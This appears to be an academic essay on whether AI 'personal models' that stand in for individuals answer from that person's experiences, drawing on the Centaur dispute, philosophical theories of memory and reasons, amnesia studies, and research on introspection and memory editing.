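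The researchers also gave the models each person's real trait scores instead of their posts. GPT-4's test answers were then fairly consistent with the scores, especially for extraversion and neuroticism, while the smaller models' answers matched less convincingly. Some of GPT-4's errors with the posts may therefore have occurred because it struggled to find a person's traits in them, or because the posts did not reveal those traits.

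### The Centaur dispute

A score can also depend on information about the right person that is irrelevant to the question. Researchers have argued about whether this is true of Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from the experiment's instructions and the participant's choices so far, but it does not stand in for a named individual. Its developers reported that it predicted choices better than models psychologists had designed for particular tasks, even for participants who were not in its training data.

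In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) altered Centaur's input on the four tasks where it had performed best. In one task, participants learn which trees grow well in two gardens, pressing one key to plant a tree and another to reject it. Liu and Ding first removed the instructions. In a second version, they also removed the descriptions of the trees and the results, leaving only the sequence of keys the participant had pressed. In a third, they kept the descriptions but replaced the instructions with an order to always choose J.

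Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or the misleading ones. When it was given only the sequence of keys, it did so on two. Its predictions were most accurate with the original input, so the task information did help. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as a participant's tendency to repeat or alternate choices.

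The misleading instruction is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the participant's earlier choices showed that they were not following the instruction to press J every time. A psychologist who understood the instruction would also have ignored it when making the same prediction. The version with only key presses is stronger evidence, because no one could work out the task from it.

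*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* supports the same diagnosis with separate experiments. Centaur beat the specialised models when it had the choice history but no task description, and did worse than them on other tasks when it had no history.

Centaur's developers had not answered questions about the criticism when Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* appeared. The article points out that Liu and Ding did not address Centaur's success with new participants. That success doesn't refute their criticism, since new participants may repeat and alternate in the same ways as the old ones. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, said that tests on four tasks do not refute the broader programme but do shift the burden of proof to those who think Centaur captures human thought.

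*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a further test, which needed no access to Centaur's workings. Centaur had to make a whole series of choices itself, without a human's real choices to continue from. In a task where the better option changes partway through, people switch after a few trials, but in some runs Centaur never did. The Llama model it was built from was worse at predicting people's next choices, but behaved more like people when it made all the choices itself. A behaviourist can fairly point out that observing more behaviour exposed the problem, though it had to be a different kind of behaviour from the kind that had produced the high scores.

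Personal models could take a similar shortcut. A model might learn from a questionnaire that someone avoids the ends of rating scales, and use that habit to predict their answers better. Because the habit is theirs, the predictions would be less accurate if they were assigned to someone else. The model would therefore pass the reassignment test without having learned anything about what the person thinks of Venice.

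### From scores to causes

Comparing two accuracy scores can show more about causes than either score alone. Park and colleagues intervened on the model's input by replacing demographic facts with interviews and surveys, and kept the questions the same. Accuracy rose by 12.4 percentage points, so the richer record must have changed many answers and brought them closer to the person's. This shows that the model's answers depend causally on the record as a whole.

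An accuracy score doesn't show which part of a person's record made the model accurate. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 percent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. The missing passages may have been irrelevant, or the remaining fifth may have contained enough of the same facts. To find out whether one memory affected one answer, a tester has to change that memory and check whether the answer changes.

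Comparing only accuracy scores could hide the effect of removing personal information. Suppose that removing Parfit's trips to Venice from his record changed ten of a model's hundred answers, five from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. The score would be the same, although ten answers had depended on the trips.

A better score also doesn't show whether the model inferred an answer or found it already stated. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, but they estimate that the interviews still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. An answer copied from a direct statement can satisfy the information version of the causal criterion without satisfying the experience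 version.

Causal resemblance is harder to establish from accuracy scores, because they compare a model's answers with people's answers, not with what led people to give them. Retesting people doesn't settle this, since someone who gives the same answer two weeks later may be drawing on the same experience as before or may just remember their earlier answer.

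## Which causal routes from an experience to an answer count

Proving that an answer depends on one memory does not show that it came from the experience in a suitable way. Suppose Parfit spent a freezing morning photographing Venice and typed his diary that evening with numb fingers, making many mistakes. Suppose also that a quirk of its training makes a model more likely to answer yes after badly typed text. Asked whether Parfit enjoyed photography, the model answers yes, and it would have been less likely to do so without that diary entry. The answer is right, and it depends on an entry that the experience caused. But the model would have been just as likely to answer yes if he had written, with the same mistakes, that he hated the whole morning's photography.

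Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, because the right cause leads to the right result by a route that seems not to count. Two areas where they have studied such chains bear on personal models. In work on memory, they ask how an experience must be connected to a later account of it, and in work on believing something for a reason, they ask how a piece of information must be connected to a conclusion. A model that works out Parfit's tastes from his trips to Venice needs both connections.

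### What remembering requires

Most recent work on memory starts from *Remembering*, a 1966 paper by C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher. According to their analysis, which Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, quote and discuss, people remember an event only if:

- they now represent the event, within certain limits of accuracy;
- they observed the event or, if it was private, such as an itch, it was theirs;
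- their experience of the event was "operative" in producing a state, or a series of states, that finally helped to produce the representation.

A person can represent an event without words or a mental image. In Martin and Deutscher's best-known example, a painter paints a scene he believes is imaginary, but it matches one he saw as a child. If the childhood experience left something in him that guided the painting, he remembers the scene without believing that he does. By the same reasoning, a model would not need to be able to identify the source of its answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) reports an objection from Dorothea Debus, who thinks a person must be disposed to take a genuine memory into account when judging what happened. The painter has no such disposition. One reply is that he does remember the scene but lacks the feeling of reliving it.

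The causal condition rules out coincidences, such as an implanted "memory" that happens to match an event the person has completely forgotten. But an experience can be operative even if something else would have produced the same result at the same time. If two diary entries are each enough to make a model answer "fog", removing either one alone doesn't change the answer, although both may be operative. On this analysis, then, causal dependence as measured by a deletion test is not strictly necessary, nor is it sufficient.

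Martin and Deutscher use the story of Kent to show why it is not enough for an experience to cause a later account of it. Kent has an accident and describes it to his friend Gray, then loses his memory of it in a second accident. Gray tells him what happened, and Kent later forgets this conversation and believes he remembers the first accident. As Langland-Hassan explains in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, that accident did cause Kent's present account, since it caused him to tell Gray. But Kent has only relearned what happened, because his account does not draw on anything the accident left in him. Martin and Deutscher therefore add that the state left by the experience must be operative when something prompts the person to recall it. Christoph Hoerl similarly contrasts someone who can describe an event only by relying on a diary entry with someone whose ability to describe it has another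 basis, and it is hard to say what that basis is without bringing in a memory trace.

Someone who has been reminded of an experience can still be remembering it. Michaelian and Robins point out in *Beyond the causal theory* that reminding differs from relearning in the role that outside information plays, not in how much of it there is. Gray could tell Kent almost everything, and Kent would still be remembering if the story brought back the smell of petrol, which Gray had never mentioned.

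An experience can also leave the wrong kind of state behind. In an example from Michaelian and Robins, Roger is hypnotised at a magic show and can afterwards be put into a highly suggestible state. While he is in it, his friend Lane describes the show and Roger accepts the description. The show helps to produce Roger's later account, but only by leaving him ready to believe what he hears. To exclude such cases, Martin and Deutscher require the state an experience leaves to be a "structural analogue" of the event, with at least as many features as the person can relate details. Most philosophers now find this too specific and ask only for a memory trace, which they usually take to be a stored mental representation that links the experience to the later account.

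The memory trace can be outside the body. Martin and Deutscher imagine creatures who each receive a factory-made metal box at birth and can remember nothing when separated from it. While connected to the box, they remember as we do, without asking it questions. A student who cannot remember a chemistry book, however, might inscribe its formulae on his palm with a hot needle and feel the marks during the examination. The whole causal chain then runs through his body, yet he remembers only what he inscribed, not what he read. Sutton and Windhorst's explanation is that the student can produce only what the marks supply, while the creatures are no more limited by their boxes than we are by our brains.

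### Remembering without a link to the event

Real memories may not have the separate traces this analysis needs. Psychological evidence suggests that people partly rebuild their memories, using material from other experiences. Langland-Hassan calls a trace "monogamous" if it enables someone to remember only the event that produced it, and "promiscuous" if several events shaped it and it can help in remembering any of them. He draws partly on his own memories of cooking. He made saag paneer once, six months ago, and remembers doing it. He has made steel-cut oatmeal about once a week for three months and can picture accurately how the first time must have gone, but he can't remember that occasion. If each breakfast had left its own trace, it would be odd for the later ones to stop him remembering the first.

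Parfit went to Venice every year, so his memories of it may have merged in the same way. A fine-tuned model's weights similarly blend the effects of all the diary entries. Anyone who insists that memory traces be monogamous, each coming from a single experience, would have to say that such a model has none.

Kirk Michaelian concludes that remembering an event does not require a causal link to it. The original experience supplies most of the content of some memories and very little of others. Michaelian argues that the same mental process may also produce accurate representations with no content from the experience, and that there is no good reason to exclude these from remembering. On his simulation theory, to remember is to imagine an episode from one's personal past, using a properly functioning system for representing that past. The system must be reliable, which distinguishes remembering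 from confabulation, in which an unreliable process invents a past. Since 2021 he has accepted that there is no compelling reason to exclude relearning, so on this view Kent may well remember his accident.

Langland-Hassan objects that the simulation theory would greatly increase the number of events people can remember. Suppose his exercise log shows that he went running 459 days ago, in shoes he has owned for two years. He can accurately picture tying them that day, so the theory apparently implies that he can remember it. Michaelian could accept this result, since he doesn't aim to preserve ordinary intuitions. He would have more trouble explaining why someone who has just come back from a familiar shop can report what they did there. They could have pictured the shop equally well before they left, so today's visit must have contributed something to their report. Langland-Hassan accepts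 promiscuous traces too, but he uses cases like this to argue for a revised causal theory.

*From Minimal Traces to Scenarios of the Past* describes Markus Werning's theory of trace minimalism, which keeps the causal link between an experience and remembering it but drops most of what a memory trace was supposed to contain. A minimal trace stores no description of the experience, and general knowledge supplies what is missing. For example, a trace of a rainy morning would not need to include wet streets, because wet streets usually come with rain. The paper also presents a computer model as a proof of principle, which is evidence that remembering could work this way but not that it does in people.

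Werning also argues that Michaelian's own reliability requirement reintroduces causation. He relies on Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two distinct events *A* and *B* occur together more often than they would by chance, so that *P*(*A* and *B*) > *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B*), then one causes the other or they have a common cause. When a reliable system represents an event as having happened, the event is more likely to have happened than it otherwise would be, so the representation and the event must be causally connected.

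The argument shows that a reliable memory system must be connected to the past, but not that each memory is caused by the experience it represents, as causal theorists want. Reliability is a property of a process over many uses, so a system that is right 95 times in 100 may still, on one occasion, fill in the right answer from general knowledge alone. A common cause also satisfies Reichenbach's principle, even if the experience plays no part in producing the answer. Parfit's patience might explain both why he waited for hours in the fog and why a model that has a description of him as patient guesses that he did. Werning replies that in common-cause cases general knowledge usually completes a larger event of which the person does have a trace, but the model that guesses from Parfit's patience has no trace of any such event.

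### Having a reason and using it

A stand-in usually has to predict what someone would choose rather than report what happened to them, so it has to draw conclusions from its record. In philosophy, the basing relation is the connection between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. On the simplest causal account, a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes it.

Deviant causal chains are also a problem for causal accounts of what it is to base a belief on a reason. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man suddenly sees Sylvia and is so rattled that he drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees her causes his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his reason for that belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* calls this kind of case the most common objection to causal accounts.

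Keith Lehrer's 1971 example of a lawyer raises the opposite problem for them. The lawyer trusts tarot cards, which have convinced him that his client is innocent. He also has conclusive evidence of this and recognises it as conclusive, but it has no effect on his belief. Lehrer thought that the evidence nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge. Bondy and Carter report in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference* that epistemologists have disagreed about the case ever since. Some accept that the lawyer bases his belief on the evidence and want a theory that allows for this, while others deny that he does.

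A personal model that has Parfit's diary in its prompt but answers from a stereotype is in the lawyer's position. It may quote the diary when asked to justify the answer, but a defender of the causal criterion has to say that the answer was not based on the diary, however well the quotation supports it.

The alternatives to the causal account that Bondy (2017) describes in *Epistemic basing relation* look less attractive for models than for people. One appeals to the reasons people would give if asked to defend their belief. A language model can produce a plausible defence from almost anything in its prompt, so meeting this standard would prove little. On the doxastic account, the basis of a belief depends on whether the reason seems good to the believer. This is doubtful even for people. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* describes bar patrons who believe, because of subliminal messages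 they are unaware of, that the bar sells hot pretzels. If they reliably respond to such messages, they may know about the pretzels on a basis they could not name.

A dispositional account is more promising. Roughly, it requires that people be disposed to revise or give up the belief if they lose the reason. Deleting a diary entry tests for something like this, but the test misses an entry that has a duplicate and wrongly passes the badly typed one. McCain (2012) uses an interventionist theory of causation to defend a causal account against both kinds of problem. A tester can apply the basic idea to a model by removing the duplicate and then checking whether removing the remaining entry changes the answer. To find out whether the model is responding to the typing mistakes, the tester can keep the mistakes but rewrite the entry so that Parfit complains about the trip.

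### Four routes in a personal model

Suppose Parfit once waited two hours in Venice for a view to clear, and discovered that he preferred it in fog. Someone asks his personal model whether he would rather photograph a city in fog or in sunshine. The model answers "fog" and mentions a long wait in Venice. It could have got there by any of these routes:

- Parfit described the morning in his diary that evening, and the model receives the entry word for word.
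- Another language model condensed the diary, and the personal model receives only the summary, which mentions the wait and the preference.
- Parfit told a relative about the morning, and years later the relative told an interviewer.
- The record contains only the label "patient, likes muted scenes", from which the model guesses that he must have stood about in the fog at some point.

None of these can strictly be remembering on Martin and Deutscher's analysis, because the model did not observe anything. Parfit helped to develop the broader concept of quasi-memory, which is like memory except that the original experience may have been someone else's. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines that surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane then seems to remember seeing a church across the water in Venice, although she has never been to Italy. Her apparent memory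 depends on Paul's experience in the right kind of way, so she quasi-remembers it. The table likewise applies each theory without requiring that the model had the original experience.

| Route | Martin and Deutscher | Minimal traces | Simulation theory | Causal account of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diary entry | Counts if the diary is a store like the metal box; otherwise relearning | Counts if writing can provide the link to the experience | Counts if the model uses entries reliably | The answer rests on the entry |
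| Model's summary | At most, counts for details kept from the diary | As for the diary, and a fragment could be enough | Counts if the summariser is reliable too | The answer rests on the summary |
| Relative's account | Relearning, as with Kent | Connects the model to the telling, not directly to the experience | Counts if the relative is reliable too | The answer rests on the account |
| Trait label | Does not count, since the label contains nothing about the morning | Does not count, since nothing connects the guess to that morning | Fails in practice, because such guesses are rarely right | The answer rests on the label |

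The last column assumes that the material caused the answer in a normal way. Even then, the immediate cause of the model's answer is something in the record. Whether the answer also comes from the morning in Venice depends on how the morning got into the record, which is a question for the theories of memory.

The summary is the hardest case for Martin and Deutscher. They allow a series of states between an experience and a memory, and the diary and its summary might count as such a series. But Langland-Hassan suggests that they meant states of the same kind, since otherwise the series could run from Kent's brain to Gray's and back. A summary seems to meet this condition because it is text made from text, though the summarising model had to interpret the diary before restating it, much as Gray had to understand Kent. Deutscher (2017), in *Memory*, describes the view that people remember only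 to the extent that they retain an analogue of some aspect of the event. On this view, the two-hour wait in the summary would count if it came from the diary, but a gondola that the summariser added would not.

Fine-tuning the model on any of this material does not bring it closer to remembering in Martin and Deutscher's sense. A fine-tuned model answers without consulting a text, like the creatures with their boxes, but that is not enough for remembering. Kent also came to speak about his accident without consulting Gray. By then he had stored Gray's story in his own brain and forgotten where it came from, but he had still only relearned what happened.

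The trait label may still causally link the morning to the answer. If the long wait in Venice helped to make Parfit patient, and he later described himself as patient in a questionnaire, the label depends on the experience. The route resembles Roger's hypnosis, because the experience has left an effect that contains no information about it. A tester who looked only for causal dependence would wrongly accept this route.

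On the simulation theory, whether a route counts depends mainly on how often it leads to the truth. Andonovski and Michaelian's *Naturalism and Simulationism in the Philosophy of Memory* describes the simulation as the work of a specialised system in the mind and brain, so it is unclear whether the theory applies to language models. If it does, it is much closer to the behavioural criterion than to the causal one. A trait label would satisfy the theory if it led to correct guesses about nearly every episode in Parfit's life, and accuracy tests would be the natural way to check this.

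Causal theories look less attractive when a memory combines the experience with information from elsewhere. Sutton and Windhorst describe someone who sees a car crash in poor light and remembers a green car as blue, until someone else tells them the right colour and they come to remember it as green. The correction replaces a mistaken detail that came from the experience, as causal theories require, with an accurate one that did not. Similarly, if Parfit misdated a trip in his diary and a relative corrected the date, a model that used only his own words would be less accurate about his life.

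### Trace or testimony

Under the causal theories, a diary entry can count only if it is a trace of the experience and not just testimony about it. The simplest argument that it is testimony is that anyone can read the entry. A stranger who read Parfit's entry could answer the question about fog, but nobody would say that the stranger remembered Venice. The personal model receives the same words as the stranger. It can add details, but only from its general knowledge of Venice or from elsewhere in the record, whereas someone who remembers a morning can often recall more of it after a while.

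Those who think Parfit's diary is a trace can point to the metal boxes, or to the philosopher Andy Clark's argument that a man with early Alzheimer's disease might remember using a notebook. But Clark's argument works only if the man uses the notebook automatically, without first consulting it and then interpreting what he finds. If Parfit wrote in his diary and put it back on the shelf, it would not qualify, even if a model later used it fluently, because it would not have been part of how he remembered.

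A better argument is that people's own traces are less direct than this contrast suggests. Rugg and Renoult (2025) think that a memory must have a causal connection to a past event, but that memories of distant events are likely to have been stored again after earlier recollections. The trace a person can now reach would then be the end of a chain that began with the original experience. A diary entry written the same evening might be fewer steps from the experience than what Parfit could recall 20 years later. This weakens the objection that a diary is too indirect, but it does not remove the objection that each step in his head was a step in his own memory, while the diary had to go through language.

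Writing can also carry information that its author never meant to convey. If Parfit gave the light on the water a full page and his hotel half a line, this is evidence of what held his attention, even though he claims nothing about it. Testimony informs us through what a witness asserts, and we rely on the witness's honesty. The proportions of the entry are more like a footprint. The same page can therefore be both testimony that there was fog and a trace of how Parfit experienced it, and which of these a model uses is partly an empirical matter. A tester could compare the original with a version that makes all the same claims but evens out the emphasis. If only the original moves the model towards Parfit's answer, the model is using more than his testimony.

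Whether a stand-in needs a trace depends on what people want it for, so no experiment can settle the question. Martin and Deutscher wanted to distinguish remembering from relearning, and for that purpose it is a serious defect in Kent's account that it came back to him through Gray. Someone who consults a model of Parfit wants to know what he would say, and has less reason to mind. They need an answer that would probably have been different if the morning had gone differently. The diary can provide this, and so can an accurate summary or an honest relative, though each retelling may break the connection. The trait label can't provide it, because the model would have guessed the same story about any patient man who liked muted scenes.

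Requiring a trace might even exclude some right answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who believes that tigers are native to Asia but has forgotten why. On one view, the belief is still based on the reason that originally caused it, although critics doubt that a reason someone no longer has can justify anything. Parfit may likewise have kept preferring fog because of that morning after he had forgotten it. A model with his diary would then give the same answer he would and cite the experience that caused his preference, which Parfit himself could no longer do.

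## Whether people's own answers come from particular memories

Judging causal resemblance requires some idea of how people arrive at their answers. If people often keep a preference after forgetting the experience that produced it, a model that relies on a diary entry about that experience is using something the person it stands in for no longer uses.

Psychologists distinguish memory of particular events (episodic memory) from general knowledge, including knowledge about oneself (semantic memory). Someone asked whether they are patient might think back to a two-hour wait, or they might simply know that they are, without recalling any event.

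### Self-knowledge without remembered events

Amnesia can impair memory for events while sparing memory for facts. *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom, 1996) describes W.J., an 18-year-old student who had suffered concussion in a fall. Five days later she could not recall any events from about the previous six months, which covered her whole time at college. The researchers read her 24 cue words and asked for a memory from that period for each. She produced none, while three other students responded to 96 percent of the cues. She still knew which classes she had taken and her teachers' names.

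W.J. then rated how well each of 80 adjectives described her at college, and rated them again four weeks later, when her memories had returned. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74, compared with 0.78 for two women who had their memories both times. The agreement between her first ratings and her boyfriend's ratings of her was 0.65, the same as for other women and their partners.

To check whether she had simply described the person she remembered from high school, the researchers had also asked her, during the amnesia, to rate herself as she was in high school. Those ratings correlated at only 0.53 with her later description of herself at college, so she apparently knew something about her college self that she could not have taken from her memories of high school. The difference between 0.53 and 0.74 was only just statistically significant, though, and Klein and colleagues accept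 that some older memories may have helped her and that the adjectives may have reminded her of events that the cue words did not.

K.C., a patient of the psychologist Endel Tulving, permanently lost all his episodic memories in a motorcycle accident. When he rated his own traits twice, his answers agreed 78 percent of the time, and they agreed with his mother's ratings of him 73 percent of the time. The accident had also changed his personality. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016) reports that his ratings matched his mother's view of his personality after the accident, not before it. He had somehow learned what he was now like, though he could not recall anything he had done since the accident.

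Some patients describe themselves as they were before their illness or injury. *Who Are You?* (2021) followed seven people with severe difficulty forming new memories. Their self-ratings stayed stable for a year and were closer to their caregivers' ratings of them before the brain injury than to the caregivers' ratings of them now. K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, also described her earlier self. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* attributes the difference between her and K.C. to semantic memory, which was largely intact in him and badly impaired in her. On this explanation, people can keep their self-knowledge up to date without remembering particular events, as long as they can still learn new facts about themselves.

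Juskenaite and colleagues propose that people may not even need stored facts to describe themselves. Someone asked if they are independent could imagine facing a problem, notice that they feel inclined to solve it alone, and conclude that they are. D.B.'s amnesia also affected some of his general knowledge. His ratings of himself agreed with his daughter's ratings of him, but his ratings of her did not agree significantly with her own, perhaps because he could consult his own reactions but not hers. The researchers had no direct test of this idea, but they suggest studying patients very soon after their personality changes, before they have had time to learn about it.

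Most of this evidence concerns character traits and may not extend to other questions. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* reports that damage to the hippocampus, a brain region that episodic memory depends on, made patients follow moral rules more often when answering moral dilemmas. But relatives also described changes in these patients' personalities, so something other than missing memories may have changed their answers. *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023) reports an exception even for traits. S.G., who had lost memories of his past, was less certain than other people of what he was like.

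### What an experience did and what its memory does now

These cases show that a person can answer some questions without remembering the relevant events, but those events may still have influenced the answers. W.J.'s first months at college may have made her more outgoing and led her to know this about herself, even though she could not recall a single day of them.

An experience can therefore matter in two ways. It has a past role if it helped form the trait or preference behind an answer. Its memory has a present role if the person draws on that memory when answering. Suppose Parfit would have said yes with 95 percent probability when asked whether he enjoyed photography. Suppose also that the probability would have been 70 percent if he had never gone to Venice, but still 95 percent if he had gone and later forgotten every trip. The trips then had a large past role, but his memories of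 them had no present role.

Suppose a model's probability of answering yes falls from 95 to 70 percent when a tester deletes the Venice entries from its record. If the causal criterion concerns the present role of memories, this model fails to resemble Parfit, because its answer depends on those entries, while his did not depend on his memories of Venice. A model that still answered yes after the deletion, because the record also contains his remark that he loved photography, would be more like him. On this reading, a deletion can therefore support the resemblance even when it doesn't change the answer.

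If the criterion concerns the past role of experiences, the fall to 70 percent looks right, but deleting the entries was not quite the right test. If Parfit had never gone to Venice, he might not have made the remark about loving photography either. To imitate a life without Venice, a tester would also have to rewrite everything in the record that the trips led to. This is much harder than deleting a few pages, because someone has to decide what those things are.

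Defenders of the experience version of the criterion probably mean the past role, since they want answers to come from a person's life and have no special reason to care whether the person was recalling it while answering. The process version also needs the present role, because it would require a model to consult a particular memory on exactly the questions where the person does.

### Asking people what influenced them

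Asking someone whether Venice mattered to them may not give a reliable answer. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people who explain their own judgments usually cannot observe the causes directly. On their account, people infer a plausible cause, and they are right when the real cause happens to be plausible.

In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. Memorising the relevant pair raised the frequency of the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10 to 20 percent on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but almost none mentioned them as a reason. They gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide", and some of them may have been right. If 10 percent would have given the answer anyway, the word pair made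 the difference for only about half of those who gave it, and even for them it may have worked partly because they knew the brand from home.

In another experiment, which was in effect an ablation, Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Removing it had no detectable effect on how moving students found the extract, but 86 percent of those who had read the passage said it had added to the impact. When the other students were shown the passage afterwards, they predicted it would have had much the same effect, so both groups were probably relying on a common idea of what makes writing moving.

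Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that their results do not show that people never know why they made a judgment. More recent evidence suggests that people often do know. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between pairs of homes that differed in nine features, such as size and kitchen quality, and then say how much each feature had counted. The correlation between each person's reports and the weights that best explained their choices averaged 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy judged the weights less well than that person did.

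About half the participants in the studies of homes seem to have used a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high (0.75 and 0.82) when those participants were excluded. The two sets of findings are compatible, since people may be good at saying which features of an option they care about but bad at noticing influences they would not have suspected. But even Morris and colleagues asked only how much a kitchen mattered, not which kitchen in someone's past had made it matter, and a question about the effect of Venice on Parfit is of the second kind.

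Research on choice blindness seems to show that people will explain choices they never made. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes experiments in which participants looked at two photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Participants detected no more than 26 percent of the swaps in the first study and 27.5 percent in a later one with 80 people. Many explained the choice by citing the eyes or mouth of the face they had rejected. The researchers compared 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 explanations of real ones and found very few differences.

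Participants may have noticed more than they reported. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, repeated the experiment on a computer with photographs of scenes and objects. Participants objected to 56 percent of the swaps at the time. When they were told about the swaps afterwards, they correctly identified more than 80 percent of the ones they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they did not mention, as happens when people are surprised. Some participants had thought they pressed the wrong key, and others had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

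This experiment weakens the claim that people are blind to their own choices. It does not prove that the earlier participants noticed too, because it gave people five seconds to look at the picture and used no card trick. It gives less support for using people's explanations as evidence of what caused their choices. Of the ten participants who never objected, eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them, so a listener would have learned nothing from those reasons about why they had chosen the other picture.

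### Memories that change to fit the answer

People also rebuild their memories, sometimes to fit what they now think. Frederic Bartlett had English readers retell a Native American story, *The War of the Ghosts*, and reported in *Remembering* (1932) that they replaced unfamiliar details with familiar ones, such as changing canoes to boats. They were filling in the story from general knowledge.

The effect can extend to people's own opinions. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment in which George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high school students' views on busing, the policy of transporting pupils between districts to racially integrate schools. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in groups whose members shared a view, and a well-prepared accomplice argued against that view. Most of those who had supported busing came to oppose it. When asked what they had originally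 thought, they recalled, on average, having opposed it, even though they knew the experimenters would check. Students who had not taken part in a discussion recalled their original opinions accurately.

For a personal model, this means that a person's answer may have shaped the memory that seems to explain it. A man who has come to love photography may, because of that love, remember his first trip to Venice as the start of it. His recollection would be vivid and sincere, and a model built from an interview with him would contain it. Deleting it might then change the model's answer a good deal, although in the man's own life the preference produced the recollection. A diary written at the time is less prone to this problem than an interview given decades later.

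### Removing one memory from a brain

Since people's reports are unreliable on this point, the direct test would be to remove one memory and ask the question again. Neuroscientists have done something like this with mice, using freezing in place of an answer. A mouse that has been shocked in a particular box, or after a particular tone, later freezes when it encounters the box or the tone.

Jin-Hee Han, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues (2009) made certain neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, especially likely to take part in storing a memory of this kind. When they killed those neurons after training, the mice no longer showed the fear. Killing a similar number of neurons at random did not have this effect. Christine Denny and colleagues (2014) suppressed the fear reversibly, using mice genetically modified so that light could silence the cells that had been active during the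 shock. Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues (2012) used light to reactivate the cells of a fear memory while the mouse was in a different, harmless box, and the mouse froze there.

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) went on to edit a memory. They shocked a mouse in one box while reactivating the cells that had been active when it was earlier in a different box. The mouse later froze in that earlier box, even though it had never been shocked there.

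These experiments firmly establish the present role of a memory. The past role is just as easy to test, because researchers can also keep some mice that never receive a shock. Nobody could have compared Parfit with a counterpart who never went to Venice, or silenced his memories of the city, since silencing requires genetic modification and light delivered into the brain. The fear of a box is also much simpler, because it comes from one recent event, while a man's love of photography may come from hundreds of events over decades, any of which might be enough without the others.

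In the closest experiment on people, which was crude, Marijn Kroes and colleagues (2014) showed two upsetting stories to patients who were receiving electroconvulsive therapy for depression, then reminded them of one story just before a treatment. A day later, the patients remembered that story worse than the other. A doctor could not justify giving a healthy person this treatment to learn why they like photography, and the stories, shown as slides, were too recent to have shaped anyone's character.

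### Substitutes for the missing comparison

A researcher can record a person's answers before and after an event and compare the change with that of similar people who did not have the experience. Suppose a woman rates her enjoyment of old cities at 70 before a week in Venice and at 82 afterwards, while similar people who stayed at home go from 70 to 73. The estimated effect of the trip is then 12 − 3 = 9 points. Her first answer must be recorded before she leaves, because people can badly misremember their earlier opinions, as the students in the busing experiment did.

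This comparison is about the effect an experience had in the past, and a tester can run it on a model too. The tester gives the model the woman's record up to the day she left, asks the question, adds her diary of the trip and asks again. If the model's answer also rises by about nine points, the diary has affected its answer roughly as the trip affected hers.

The estimate for the woman herself is the weak point. She chose to go to Venice, perhaps because she was already becoming interested in old cities. Her answers also vary for no lasting reason, as did more than a third of the variation in the questionnaire data that Ahn and colleagues analysed. Averaging over a thousand travellers would remove most of this noise, but it would give the effect of Venice on travellers in general. A model that shifted by that amount for everyone would have replaced a stereotype about people with one about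 trips.

Experiments on a single person avoid the problem of averages. A researcher cannot remove a memory but can bring it to mind, by asking the same question on many days and mentioning the trip first on a random half of them. If the answers differ between days with and without the reminder, thinking of the trip affects them. But a reminder may influence someone who would not have thought of the trip unprompted, so a difference shows that the memory can affect the person's answers now, not that it usually does.

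The number of repetitions needed is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a reminder raises the probability of a yes from 70 to 80 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 290 independent answers with the reminder and 290 without it. A person would start repeating earlier answers long before then, whereas a tester can easily put a question to a model 580 times with nothing carried over from one time to the next. Testing for causal resemblance means comparing the reminder's effect on the person with its effect on the model, and the estimate for the person will usually be less precise.

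The person's own account of what caused their answers is still the easiest substitute. Morris and colleagues' findings support relying on it for what someone values in a choice, such as a quiet street or good light. For the effect of a single past event, it is better to treat the account as a hypothesis and, where possible, test it with a before-and-after comparison or reminders.

### Results that would favour each position

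The behavioural criterion is easier to defend if people answer almost entirely from general self-knowledge. Reminders of particular events would then rarely change their answers, and a person's earlier answers would predict later ones as well as a diary does. Requiring a model to use particular memories would demand something people do not do themselves, without making the model more accurate. The trait ratings of W.J. and K.C. suggest that people do rely on general self-knowledge.

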